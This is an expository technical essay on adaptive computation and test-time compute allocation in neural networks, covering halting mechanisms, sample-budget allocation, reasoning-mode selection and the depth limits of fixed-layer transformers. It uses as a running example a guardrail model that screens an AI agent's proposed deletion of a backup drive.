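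These targets leave out the cost term in the formula for the value of computation. If further segments never made an answer worse, an accurate head would always score continuing at least as high as halting, and the model would run to the limit on every puzzle. Early stopping therefore depends on errors in the estimates or on a risk that more computation will spoil a correct answer. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026), which applies the design to a compact language model, encourages earlier stopping by adding a hand-set constant of 0.35 to the halt score during use.

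Later work suggests that the continue value is unnecessary. Training it requires a second pass through the network to obtain the next segment's estimates. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed it from her Tiny Recursive Model and trained the head only to predict whether the current answer is correct. On difficult Sudokus, accuracy was 87.4 percent without the continue value and 86.1 percent with it. Baek, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, report that the halt value alone "performs comparably" in their recursive model, and their released code uses only the halt value. They give no figures for this comparison, so the measured evidence is a single ablation on one type of puzzle.

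Without the continue value, the head estimates only how likely the current answer is to be correct, not what further computation would achieve. The code stops when this estimate exceeds 50 percent. On a puzzle the model cannot solve, a well-calibrated estimate stays low, so the model uses all its segments to no benefit.

Several of these models use the halting head only in training, where it saves time by determining when to replace a puzzle with a new one. When tested, they answer every question with an externally fixed budget, even though they contain a trained stopping rule. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model runs all 16 segments when tested, and *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) describes the same practice for her Tiny Recursive Model. Baek and colleagues disable halting in their main inference procedure to make comparisons fair. *Hierarchical Reasoning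 Models* (2025) had to modify the original code before the halting head could stop the model during evaluation.

### A fixed total with a learned distribution

Some networks use a trained component to allocate computation but still spend the same amount on every question of a given length. In a mixture-of-experts network, a layer contains many alternative subnetworks called experts, and a trained router typically sends each token to a fixed number of them. Every token then receives the same amount of computation, but from different parameters. Xue and colleagues class this routing as a choice of function rather than a choice of budget.

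*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that comes closer to allocating a budget. At a given layer, a router scores each token, and only the k highest-scoring tokens go through the layer's computations. The others skip them and pass on unchanged. Engineers choose k before training, so the total computation is predictable, but the router determines which tokens receive it.

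Suppose a network has 80 layers, the input has 1,000 tokens, and each layer processes 125 of them. The total is 80 × 125 = 10,000 token computations, compared with 80,000 in an ordinary network. One token may go through all 80 layers and another through none. If the input to a guardrail includes the statement that last night's second copy failed, the router might send those words through many layers or very few without changing the total.

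The router's scores cannot change the total computation, so it needs no ponder cost and learns from the ordinary prediction loss. The layer multiplies its result for each selected token by the router's score, so the gradient shows whether a larger or smaller score would have improved the prediction.

Mixture-of-Depths combines a fixed budget with learned allocation. The budget for the whole question is set externally, and no trained component can raise or lower it, but a trained component selects which computation the question receives. The Scientist AI's "system 2" mode has the same combination if the code fixes the number of samples. In both designs, checking that the total never changes does not show an operator how the network distributes it.

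### Imitating an optimal split between questions

A budget can also be shared between questions. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model answers each question by majority vote, and a separate classifier chooses in advance whether the vote uses 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples. The method aims to maximize the number of correct answers while keeping the average number of samples per question within a target B.

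The researchers first find the best split for a set of training questions. They collect 48 responses to each question, divide them into groups of each permitted size, and measure how often the majority is correct. Then they set a price λ per sample, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and give each question the number of samples b that maximises:

accuracy(b) − λb

This has the form of the value of computation, with accuracy measuring the quality of the answer and the sampling penalty accounting for the computation used. Raising the penalty never raises the average number of samples, so a simple search can find a penalty that brings the average close to B.

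Three invented questions illustrate the calculation. The model answers an easy question correctly 95 percent of the time and a very hard one 5 percent of the time, regardless of the number of samples. On the third question, its accuracy is 50 percent with one or two samples, 62 percent with four, 75 percent with eight and 82 percent with sixteen. With a penalty of 0.03 per sample, the third question's net value is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50 with four samples and 0.75 − 0.24 = 0.51 with eight. Every other option gives a lower value, so the third question gets eight samples. The other two get one each, for an average of 3.33 samples per question. If the penalty rises to 0.035, the third question gets four samples and the average falls to 2.

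No single price produces an average of 3 in this example. Zhai and colleagues claim that their search solves the original problem exactly, but in general that holds only if some price produces a split that uses exactly the target budget. Otherwise, the split is optimal for the budget it actually uses, which may be slightly below the target.

Measuring accuracy at every budget takes far too much computation to do for each new question, so the researchers train a classifier to predict the optimal budget from information that is quick to compute. Their framework permits a small neural network, but they used an ensemble of decision trees in the experiments. Its 16 inputs include the length of the question, whether the question contains fractions, and an estimate of the language model's uncertainty from a single pass. They train it by supervised learning, with the calculated optimum as the label.

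No question can receive more than 16 samples, but the average can exceed its target if the classifier chooses too many samples for too many questions. Zhai and colleagues prove that the excess is at most the classifier's error rate times the difference between the largest and smallest budgets. With an error rate of 9 percent, about what they report, the average could exceed the target by up to 0.09 × 15 = 1.35 samples. In their tests, it generally stayed below the target.

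A halting head can also learn by supervised imitation. In *RecurTrace* (2026), the head copies an oracle that compares the loss on the answer at different depths of the same forward pass. *RecurTrace* freezes all other parameters while training the head, so the stopping decision cannot influence how the rest of the network learns to compute. The model performs at least 2 loops and at most 16. Between those limits, it stops when the head's probability of continuing falls below a threshold.

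### Choosing a reasoning mode in the first token

In *Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), the language model chooses how much to reason. It reads a maths problem and an instruction listing three modes, and its first token must name one of them: NoThink for the quickest possible answer, Short for brief reasoning, or Long for extended reasoning. The same parameters produce both the choice and the reasoning, with no separate router. The model also decides when to stop within the mode's limit.

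The training reward depends on the mode and length of the response. A correct NoThink answer receives 1.25 at 256 tokens and 1.14 at 800. A correct Short answer also receives 1.14 at 800 tokens, but its reward falls more slowly, reaching 1.00 at 3,000. A correct Long answer receives 1.00 at any length. Incorrect answers receive 0, and a response that names no mode receives −0.5. NoThink therefore gives the highest reward on problems the model can solve within about 800 tokens, Short on those that take up to about 3,000, and Long on the rest.

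The training algorithm generates eight responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two NoThink responses are correct after 256 tokens and two are wrong, two Short responses are correct after 800 tokens, and two Long responses are correct. The average reward is 0.85. Short responses score 0.29 above it and Long ones 0.15 above, while the four NoThink responses score 0.22 below it on average. Training on this group makes the model more likely to choose Short as its first token on similar problems, although the rewards depend on what it wrote hundreds of tokens later.

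This kind of training can collapse to a single mode, because a mode with a small advantage appears more often, gets more reinforcement, and then appears even more often. An earlier two-mode version collapsed this way on arithmetic puzzles of nearly uniform difficulty. Kassenaar and colleagues now force some responses into each mode early in training, and add a correction that favours correct answers in underused modes and penalises wrong ones in overused modes. The correction aims for each mode to be used a third of the time.

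NoThink also has a hard cap of 1,024 tokens, and Short has a cap of 3,000. Answers that come after the cap count as wrong, so the model cannot choose NoThink and then reason at length. Long has no cap of its own, but the response must fit in a context of 16,384 tokens. These limits are external, while the model learns during training which mode to use for each problem.

### Three training signals

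The trained components in these designs learn from a gradient, by imitating a calculated optimum, or from a reward for a sampled choice. The table groups the designs by training signal and gives the information and the external limit for each.

| Design | What the trained component reads | Training signal | External limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | The state after each update | Gradient through the prediction loss and ponder cost | 100 updates per input in most experiments |
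| Probabilistic ACT with the relaxation | The result of each step | Gradient through the prediction loss and expected number of steps | 5 or 18 steps per block, depending on the image network |
| PonderNet | The state after each step | Gradient through the expected loss and departure from the prior | 20 steps in the parity test |
| Mixture-of-Depths | Each token's representation at a layer | Gradient through the prediction loss alone | k tokens per routed layer |
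| Classifier of Zhai and colleagues | 16 features of the question | Imitation of the calculated optimum | 16 samples |
| Halting head of *RecurTrace* | The state after each loop | Imitation of an oracle | 16 loops |
| Halt value alone | The state after each segment | Label for whether the current answer is correct | 16 segments |
| Halt and continue values | The state after each segment | Reward for a correct answer, through the next segment's estimate | 16 segments |
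| Model of Kassenaar and colleagues | The problem and the list of modes | Reward for the sampled mode and response | 1,024 or 3,000 tokens in the brief modes; the context in Long |

The gradient through a penalty term measures how a slight change in a halting score would alter the loss. In ACT, this includes effects on later predictions, because the averaged state carries over to the next input. The calculation linking those effects to the halting unit is fully known, and training does not try a stopping point and then reward or penalise it for what followed.

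Imitation trains the allocator on results that researchers have already collected. The classifier of Zhai and colleagues learns that a question should get eight samples because people measured how well eight worked. If it chooses four and the vote would still have been correct, the training loss counts the choice as an error. The halt value alone also learns from labels, but its label describes the current answer rather than the best stopping point.

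Training uses a decision's later results directly only when it rewards a sampled choice. In the design of Kassenaar and colleagues, the model names a mode and writes its response. The outcome then makes it more or less likely to name that mode again. REINFORCE trains halting decisions in the same way. Q-learning with a continue value is less direct because it uses an estimate of success after the next segment instead of the final outcome. If the halt value alone performs as well, designers can remove the continue value's training signal from such models with little loss in performance.

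All the rewards here depend on whether an answer matches the solution in a fixed dataset, and those for the reasoning modes also depend on the length of the response. These are later results but not effects on the world, so consequence-invariant training does not forbid rewarding them. It would forbid rewarding the choice of mode for an answer's effects on the world.

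## What equal budgets cost in accuracy and compute

A company that screens 1,000 actions and can afford 4,000 samples could give each action four. It could also take samples from easy cases and spend them where they are more likely to correct an error. The allocation problem is to choose the budgets b₁, b₂ and so on that maximise total accuracy within a total budget B:

maximise Σ Aᵢ(bᵢ), subject to Σ bᵢ ≤ B

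Here Aᵢ(b) is the probability that the system answers question i correctly with budget b. Suppose one more sample would add 3 percentage points on one question, while the last sample on another added only 1. Moving that sample to the first question gains 2 points overall. At the optimum no such move helps, so the last sample adds the same amount on every question, apart from rounding. This assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further sample on a question adds less than the one before. A question on which an extra sample would add less than the common gain receives no extra samples. Zhai and colleagues search for this common gain when they calculate their optimal split.

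The optimal allocation does not favour the hardest questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, Nguyen (2026) analyses a simplified case in which a question counts as solved once any sample is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, then after m samples the next one adds p(1 − p)ᵐ to the chance of solving the question. After four samples, the next one adds about 8 percentage points if p is 0.2, 1 point if p is 0.01, and almost nothing if p is 0.9.

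Unequal budgets also help only if a larger budget improves the answers to some questions. Kassenaar and colleagues found almost no such questions among the arithmetic puzzles on which their earlier two-mode model collapsed. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens, and the model did not solve the remaining puzzles when given more, so a short equal budget was already close to optimal.

### Neyman allocation

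If the samples estimate a probability, as in the Scientist AI's "system 2" mode, the allocation problem has an exact solution known as Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who applied it to surveys in 1934. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of a single sample on question i. The average of nᵢ independent samples then has variance σᵢ²/nᵢ, and the aim is to minimise the sum of these variances for a total of N samples. One more sample on question i reduces the sum by about σᵢ²/nᵢ². Making this reduction equal on all questions gives:

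nᵢ = N · σᵢ / Σσⱼ

Neyman allocation gives each question a share of the samples proportional to its standard deviation. If nine questions have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a tenth has 0.5, it divides 1,400 samples into 100 for each of the nine and 500 for the tenth. Yes-or-no samples have a standard deviation of 0.1 when about 1 percent of them are "yes" and 0.5 when exactly half are. The total variance is 9 × 0.01/100 + 0.25/500 = 0.0014. An equal split gives every question 140 samples and a total variance of about 0.0024. Under the equal split, another sample on the tenth question would reduce the variance 25 times as much as one on any other question.

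To bring the variance down to 0.0014, an equal split needs about 2,429 samples, or 1.73 times as many. For k questions, the factor is:

k · Σσᵢ² / (Σσᵢ)² = 1 + CV²

CV is the coefficient of variation of the σᵢ, their standard deviation divided by their mean. In the example, the mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the factor is 1 + 0.857² ≈ 1.73. Equal budgets lose nothing if all questions are equally variable, and they often lose little otherwise. For example, if the correct probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, yes-or-no samples give a factor of only 1.08.

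An equal split can waste far more samples if the company wants the same precision on every question. Bringing each variance in the example down to 0.0005 takes 500 samples for the tenth question and 20 for each of the others, or 680 in total. An equal split has to give all ten questions 500 samples, or 5,000 in total, more than seven times as many.

These calculations assume that the standard deviations are known, or can at least be estimated with little computation. A programmer could estimate them from a few pilot samples on each question, but those samples use up part of the budget and can give wrong estimates. In the backup example, there is a 60 percent chance that none of ten pilot samples includes the case in which the second copy is missing. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign the question no further samples.

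### Gwern's argument that tools benefit from agency

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern uses such savings to argue that agents will outcompete tools. A tool AI calculates an answer and leaves any action to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could take this form. Gwern first objects on economic grounds, arguing that customers want the task done and that a person who approves every step slows it down.

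Gwern's second objection applies even to a system that only answers questions. An algorithm that can learn to act can also learn which parts of an input to examine, which data to train on and how long to compute. He lists the "amount of computation" among the actions internal to a computation, and cites Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet as examples. He says this helps because most data points are far from any decision boundary or easy to predict, so extra computation on them is wasted. Denying a predictor these choices would make it less accurate for the same amount of computation, which would give competitors a reason to allow them.

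Gwern also gives a short proof that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. An agent can decide to do nothing except answer, so it can match any tool, and it can do better wherever another action helps. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting helps. The proof doesn't show how large the difference is or whether training will find the better policy. The same reasoning shows that the best possible trained allocator is at least as good as any hand-written rule it could imitate, but the allocators that researchers actually train may be worse.

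Several of Gwern's examples, such as sequential trials like Wald's test, need no trained component. An adaptive experimental design can gain 50 percent or more over even allocation by concentrating on quantities that prove hard to estimate. If customers look at two random queues and join the shorter, the longest expected delay grows far more slowly with the number of queues than if they join one at random. A programmer can write each of these rules in a few lines. Gwern's argument is therefore a case against a fixed sample count, but not obviously against a hand-written rule that adapts to the question.

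In the queue example, comparing two queues gives nearly all the benefit, and comparing three or more adds little. If inference budgets work the same way, a crude rule would capture most of the savings and a trained allocator would improve on it only slightly. Gwern expects learning to matter more than that. He quotes Google engineer Jeff Dean's proposal to apply learning wherever programmers now use heuristics for decisions. He concedes that learned choices are harder to implement and can take much more computation to train, but he expects their advantage to grow with larger datasets and harder tasks.

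### Adaptive rules that need no training

Nguyen tested a very simple rule that draws two samples for every question and stops there if they agree. It splits the remaining budget equally among the questions whose samples disagree, then takes a majority vote on each question. With four questions and a budget of 16 samples, if the first two samples agree on two questions, the other two questions get six samples each in total. The rule has no trained allocator and no threshold to tune, and it uses exactly the planned total.

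The experiment covered five open-weight models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters and five benchmarks in mathematics, arithmetic and formal logic. The table gives the average accuracy over all models and benchmarks. Every method except the one in the first row averaged four samples per question.

| Method | Who or what decides the budget | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per question | Fixed | 54.7% |
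| Four samples per question | Fixed | 57.1% |
| More samples for longer questions | Hand-written rule | 57.2% |
| More samples for questions that the language model labels hard | The language model, without training for this task | 56.1% |
| Next sample wherever a statistical model expects the largest gain | Hand-written rule | 53.9% |
| Stop at a confidence threshold | Hand-written rule with a tuned threshold | 58.8% |
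| Stop if two samples agree | Hand-written rule | 59.4% |

Three extra samples per question raised accuracy by 2.4 points when every question received the same number. Redistributing those samples by agreement added another 2.3 points, nearly doubling their benefit. The gain over a uniform budget ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 points across models. Nine of the 15 comparisons on the three smaller models showed statistically significant improvements.

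The confidence-threshold rule is a closer competitor, and it scored slightly higher on the two largest models. However, Nguyen tuned its threshold separately for every model, benchmark and budget so that it used four samples on average, which gave it an advantage that an operator would often lack.

A more sophisticated rule can do worse than a fixed budget. PETS, the statistical method in the table, resembles metalevel control because it estimates the value of each possible next sample. In Nguyen's runs, it scored lower than taking a single sample per question. Nguyen attributes this to a warm-up sample that used a quarter of the budget before adaptation began. PETS caught up with the agreement rule at 16 samples per question.

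The language model's own difficulty labels did not work as well as agreement either. Nguyen asked the model to sort questions into easy and hard before answering, but allocating samples by those labels did worse on average than giving every question four samples. Two of the benchmarks include difficulty labels written by people. On those benchmarks, allocating by the human labels gave the smallest model too few samples on 14.1 percent of the questions it could solve with 16, compared with 10.0 percent under the agreement rule.

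The advantage over a uniform budget shrinks as the budget grows. At an average of 16 samples, the agreement rule did not significantly beat a uniform budget on any combination of model and benchmark, because most questions already had enough samples.

A guardrail could not adopt this rule unchanged. In the backup example, the first two samples both include a second copy about 90 percent of the time. In those cases, the rule would stop sampling at an estimated risk of 0.1 percent and allow the deletion, whereas a fixed budget of a thousand samples would nearly always block it. Early stopping works for voting because a rare sample seldom changes the most common answer, but a rare sample can contribute most of an estimated risk. A guardrail would need a confidence sequence instead, which saves far fewer samples on close cases.

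### Trained estimates of difficulty

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues sorted competition mathematics problems into five levels by how difficult they were for a version of Google's PaLM 2 model. For each level and budget, they chose the method, such as searching among partial solutions or revising an earlier answer, that had worked best on other problems. They compared this approach with best-of-N sampling, in which a trained verifier scores N independent answers and the code returns the best one. Their approach matched best-of-N sampling with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 16 instead of 64.

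The baseline and the adaptive system each used a uniform budget at every point of comparison. The adaptive system varied only how it used each question's samples. Snell and colleagues also estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per question and left that compute out of the comparison. The fourfold saving therefore reflects the benefit of knowing a question's difficulty, before subtracting the compute needed to estimate it.

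Zhai and colleagues avoid most of that loss with their classifier, which predicts from features of the question how many samples a vote should use. They tested it on 200 competition problems from the MATH benchmark with three language models, and on 200 grade-school problems from GSM8K with one. On MATH with DeepSeek-V3 and a target of two samples per question, the classifier's allocation reached 56.2 percent accuracy using 1.87 samples on average, compared with 51.7 percent when every question got two samples.

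A uniform budget of two samples is a weak baseline for majority voting, because two votes either agree or tie. DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.8 percent with one sample, and a second brought no gain. The largest reported improvement, a relative 12.8 percent, also compares unequal numbers of samples. The target was three samples, but three was not a permitted budget, so the uniform baseline rounded down to two while the classifier used an average of 2.58. A baseline that assigned budgets at random could use nearly three. With DeepSeek-V3, the classifier beat that baseline by 4.1 points while using slightly fewer samples.

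The only hand-written adaptive rule in the experiment gave longer questions more samples. At a target of 1.5 samples on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 94.6 to 95.5 percent, more than half of the classifier's improvement to 96.2 percent. On MATH with DeepSeek-V3, it achieved only about a tenth of the classifier's improvement. Zhai and colleagues conclude that allocation requires a learned mapping, but their one hand-written rule relied on question length, which is a poor measure of difficulty. Length barely helped in Nguyen's experiment, where agreement between samples worked much better.

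The evaluation probably overstates how well the classifier would do on new questions. The average compute reported for the calculated optimum in the main results matches its average over all 200 questions, which suggests that the evaluation included questions from the classifier's training set. In a separate test with random splits of the data, the classifier chose the optimal budget 82 percent of the time, compared with 91 to 99 percent in the main results. Chance also inflates the optimum's measured accuracy, because Zhai and colleagues used the same 48 responses to choose each question's budget and to measure the resulting accuracy. At 16 samples per vote, those responses provide only three votes for each question.

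That separate test also showed that a trained allocator can end up with an effectively fixed budget. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a small neural network all learned to give nearly every question one sample, and their accuracy was about 48 percent. Two kinds of decision-tree ensemble reached 53 percent with an average of slightly more than two samples per question.

Even at a target of three samples, the calculated optimum gives 63 to 69 percent of the MATH questions only one, because the model either answers them correctly at once or keeps failing. Extra samples help most on questions of medium difficulty. Moving from one sample to 16 raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on those questions, but by only 3 to 4 points on the hardest level.

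### Choosing the length of reasoning

Reasoning models also use more computation than easy questions need. Xingyu Chen and colleagues examined this tendency, called overthinking, in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kassenaar and colleagues started from used an average of 1,930 tokens on GSM8K's grade-school problems, although the model itself determined when to stop.

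Training this model to choose among three reasoning modes cut its average response on the 500 competition problems of MATH500 by 41 percent, from 4,743 to 2,810 tokens. Accuracy fell from 79.6 to 78.2 percent. The comparison favors the trained model, however, because the starting model's only limit was its 16,384-token context. An operator could also have shortened every response without training the model to choose a mode.

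Kassenaar and colleagues therefore trained three further models, each restricted to one mode. These are only rough equivalents of tuned uniform budgets, since each model still determines when to stop within its mode. The Short model scored 72.7 percent with 2,030 tokens, and the Long model scored 80.2 percent with 4,507. Sending questions at random to one or the other would match the adaptive model's 78.2 percent at about 3,850 tokens. The adaptive model uses 27 percent fewer. Kassenaar and colleagues say the fixed modes need 27 percent more, but by their figures the difference is 37 percent.

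The same calculation for the other benchmarks shows how much of the saving comes from shorter answers in general and how much comes from choosing a mode for each question. AIME is a much harder mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Fixed modes mixed at random, at the adaptive model's accuracy | Adaptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,930 tokens, 83.1% correct | About 820 tokens | 459 tokens, 78.1% correct |
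| MATH500 | 4,743 tokens, 79.6% correct | About 3,850 tokens | 2,810 tokens, 78.2% correct |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 12,266 tokens, 24.8% correct | About 10,900 tokens | 10,716 tokens, 24.9% correct |

On MATH500, slightly less than half of the total saving comes from shorter answers in general. On GSM8K, the share is about three quarters, and the adaptive model also loses five points of accuracy. Some of the reasoning that looked excessive on these easy problems was evidently useful. On AIME, nearly every problem needs long reasoning, and choosing a mode saves only about 2 percent.

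The experiment had no hand-written adaptive baseline, such as code that has the model generate two brief answers and reason at length only if they disagree. Two answers from the model restricted to NoThink, the briefest mode, would take about 2,200 tokens per problem on MATH500. To stay within the adaptive model's average of 2,810, the code could use long reasoning on only about one problem in seven. That would probably be too few, because NoThink answers are wrong on a third of the problems. The trained model has an advantage here because it estimates difficulty before generating any of the answer. However, the evidence comes from only one small model trained on one type of mathematics.

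### Reasoning models with a shared budget

A model that can decide how long to reason about one question may not be able to divide a budget well among several. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a single token budget per exam. The models were given all the questions and their point values at the start, and could skip questions or answer them in any order. They included previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, but none were from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

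The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, with an average correlation of 0.68 between a question's position and when a model worked on it. Later questions received fewer tokens, especially on longer exams. A question's point value had almost no effect on how many tokens it received, with a correlation of 0.00 on the shortest exams and 0.11 on the longest. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23 percent.

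Fan and colleagues also used separate attempts of up to 40,960 tokens each to estimate which questions offered the most points per token. In exams of ten questions ordered from easy to hard, the models were no better than chance at selecting those questions. They used about a third of their reasoning tokens on questions that the same model had failed to solve in its separate attempt. In exams where easy questions carried more points, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower if the hard questions, which offered fewer points per token, came first.

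Telling the models to plan their budget helped them reach more questions but did not make them favour those worth more points. The smaller models' coverage of the 20-question exams rose from 40 to 54 percent, but the number of tokens they used on each question remained almost unrelated to its point value.

The simplest external rule is an equal split. Fan and colleagues tested it by giving each question its own prompt and an equal share of the tokens. When the models allocated the tokens themselves, they scored 2.6 points higher than under the equal split on exams of five questions, 0.4 points lower with ten, and 5.0 points lower with 20. All seven models did worse than the equal split on the longest exams. Separate prompts also keep questions from interfering with one another, so poor allocation may not explain the whole difference.

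These models had not been trained to divide a shared budget, unlike Kassenaar and colleagues' model, which learned to match its reasoning mode to the difficulty of each problem. A model that is good at solving the questions is apparently not necessarily good at allocating tokens among them. An operator who gives a capable model one budget for many questions may get worse results than one who divides the tokens equally in code.

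### How much of the saving needs learning

None of these experiments compares a trained allocator with a strong hand-written adaptive rule at the same budget, so we can only infer how much learning contributes. Learning's contribution appears to depend on whether the system draws many samples or writes one long chain of reasoning.

With repeated sampling, much of a question's difficulty can be inferred from its samples, and simple code can use that information. The hand-written agreement rule gained 2.3 points on average over a uniform four samples per question, but had no significant gain over a uniform 16. The classifier of Zhai and colleagues gained about 4 points over random allocation at a target of three samples. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, and nobody has shown that the classifier would beat the agreement rule. Its clearest advantage is at averages below two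 samples per question, where not every question can have a second sample to compare with the first.

With a single chain of reasoning, choosing a mode for each question saved 44 percent of the tokens on GSM8K, 27 percent on MATH500 and about 2 percent on AIME, compared with fixed modes at the same accuracy. A hand-written rule would need extra answers to estimate a question's difficulty, so more of this saving probably depends on learning.

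The Scientist AI's "system 2" mode uses repeated sampling. Its designers could set the number of samples with a hand-written stopping rule without losing any advantage that these experiments have clearly demonstrated. They would lose more if they also ruled out adaptive rules, especially for a guardrail that has to be equally precise about every action, or if the Predictor had to reach its answers through long chains of reasoning.

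## What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Giving every question the same budget is inefficient, but an operator can usually recover the lost accuracy by increasing the budget. A fixed number of layers can reduce accuracy in a way that more samples do not fix. On some problems, a network of fixed depth probably has to fail once the input is long enough, even if every layer is much wider.

Suppose the company keeps its backups on five drives in five slots. Technicians have rearranged the drives 1,024 times, and a log records each rearrangement and the slot where the only good backup started. An AI agent proposes to wipe the drive in slot 3. To screen the proposal, the predictor has to work out whether the good backup is now in that slot.

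### Serial depth

A person following the log entry by entry would take 1,024 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. But any two successive rearrangements can be combined into one without knowing where the drives were. If 512 clerks each combine two neighbouring entries at the same time, 512 rearrangements remain. A second round leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. The clerks perform 1,023 combinations, but the serial depth is only ten. A million entries take 20 rounds, and in general n entries take log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

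Drawing a thousand samples takes a thousand times as much computation as drawing one, but adds no serial depth apart from the final averaging. Wider layers also do more computation in parallel without adding serial steps. They can reduce the number of rounds by combining more entries at a time, but the required size grows steeply. A lookup table for combining two rearrangements of five drives has 120² = 14,400 rows. A table for combining five rearrangements at once reduces the number of rounds for 1,024 entries from ten to five, but has about 25 billion rows.

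This does not yet prove that a fixed number of layers must fail, because there could be a shortcut. For example, averaging a million numbers by adding them in pairs takes 20 rounds, but a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can average them in a single attention layer.

### The circuit class TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved an upper limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of each number inside the network is proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That precision is enough to give every token its own address, since 20 bits can distinguish a million tokens.

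Merrill and Sabharwal showed that such a network can solve only problems in TC0, a class defined by circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of yes-or-no inputs and checks whether at least k are "yes". A problem is in TC0 if circuits of these gates can solve it with the same depth for every input length and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. Merrill and Sabharwal also require the circuits to be uniform, meaning that one simple program can generate them for all lengths.

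The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit. The calculations on one or two tokens read only some multiple of log n bits, say c log₂ n. Those bits have n^c possible values, so a circuit of depth 3 can list every case and its result. Attention also has to add up n numbers, which threshold circuits can do at a constant depth, s. For a network with L layers, the total depth comes to:

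3 + (9 + 2s) · L

With 80 layers, this is 723 + 160s, whether the log has ten entries or ten million.

Adding blank tokens to the input gives the network more positions to compute in but does not remove this limit. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a fixed-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if its width or its number of blank tokens grows as a power of the input length. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that, with enough blank tokens, such networks can solve every problem in TC0.

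Whether the drive problem is outside TC0 depends on a conjecture. The clerks' method corresponds to a circuit of two-input gates whose depth grows with log n, and the problems such circuits can solve form the class NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that combining rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 solution would make the two classes equal. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it. With four or fewer objects, a shortcut lets TC0 circuits solve the problem. Asking about only one drive doesn't make the problem easier, because five such questions reveal the whole arrangement.

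If the conjecture is true, every transformer that fits the assumptions gives a wrong answer for some log, regardless of training. The theorem does not establish how long that log is or how often the transformer would be wrong, and a transformer could still be right about most logs of any length.

Some limits rest on safer conjectures. Merrill and Sabharwal give the example of deciding whether a set of simple if-then rules is consistent, which is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. This problem is outside TC0 as long as TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable in polynomial time, which would follow if TC0 and NC1 differ but might be true even if they don't. Nobody knows how to solve it in a number of rounds proportional to log n. A guardrail that has to work out the consequences of hundreds of interlocking access rules could therefore run out of layers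 much sooner than one that tracks drives. The same limit would apply to a long plan worked out within one pass.

### Where trained networks fail

The 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal also estimates how many layers the drive problem needs at a given length. They construct a transformer that follows the clerks' method for n rearrangements with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. That is 45 layers for 1,024 rearrangements and 85 for a million, and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. (Their own figure of 440,000 leaves out the rounding.) The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them.

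They therefore trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. They used the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, which are as hard to combine as the full 120. For each depth, they recorded the longest sequence on which the best training run was still at least 95 percent accurate. The results fit this line closely:

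layers = 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, six layers are enough for about 23 rearrangements, and 24 layers are enough for about 310. The company's log of 1,024 entries would need about 32 layers.

Widening the network helped far less. At six layers, each doubling of the width let it handle only about seven more rearrangements. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 2¹⁴⁸ to handle 1,024 entries.

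An 80-layer network trained only on this task could therefore probably follow a log of several hundred thousand entries. The depth limit matters more for a general predictor, because it has to learn the method alongside everything else and one step of real reasoning often takes more than one table lookup.

### Written steps and repeated layers

A language model can add serial depth by writing down intermediate results. In the drive problem, it can write the new arrangement of the drives after each log entry, so the next forward pass only has to apply one more entry. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that transformers can solve this problem if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length. The same holds for any problem that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can solve by reading the input once. If the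 number of steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The proofs assume an idealised form of attention and slightly more general normalisation than usual.

A few written steps are not enough, because the 2025 paper shows that transformers remain in TC0 when the number of steps is proportional to log n. This matters for the Scientist AI's "system 2" mode, in which the Explainer could propose statements about where the backup was after every hundredth entry, and the Predictor could evaluate each one given the one before. But the number of statements would have to grow with the length of the log.

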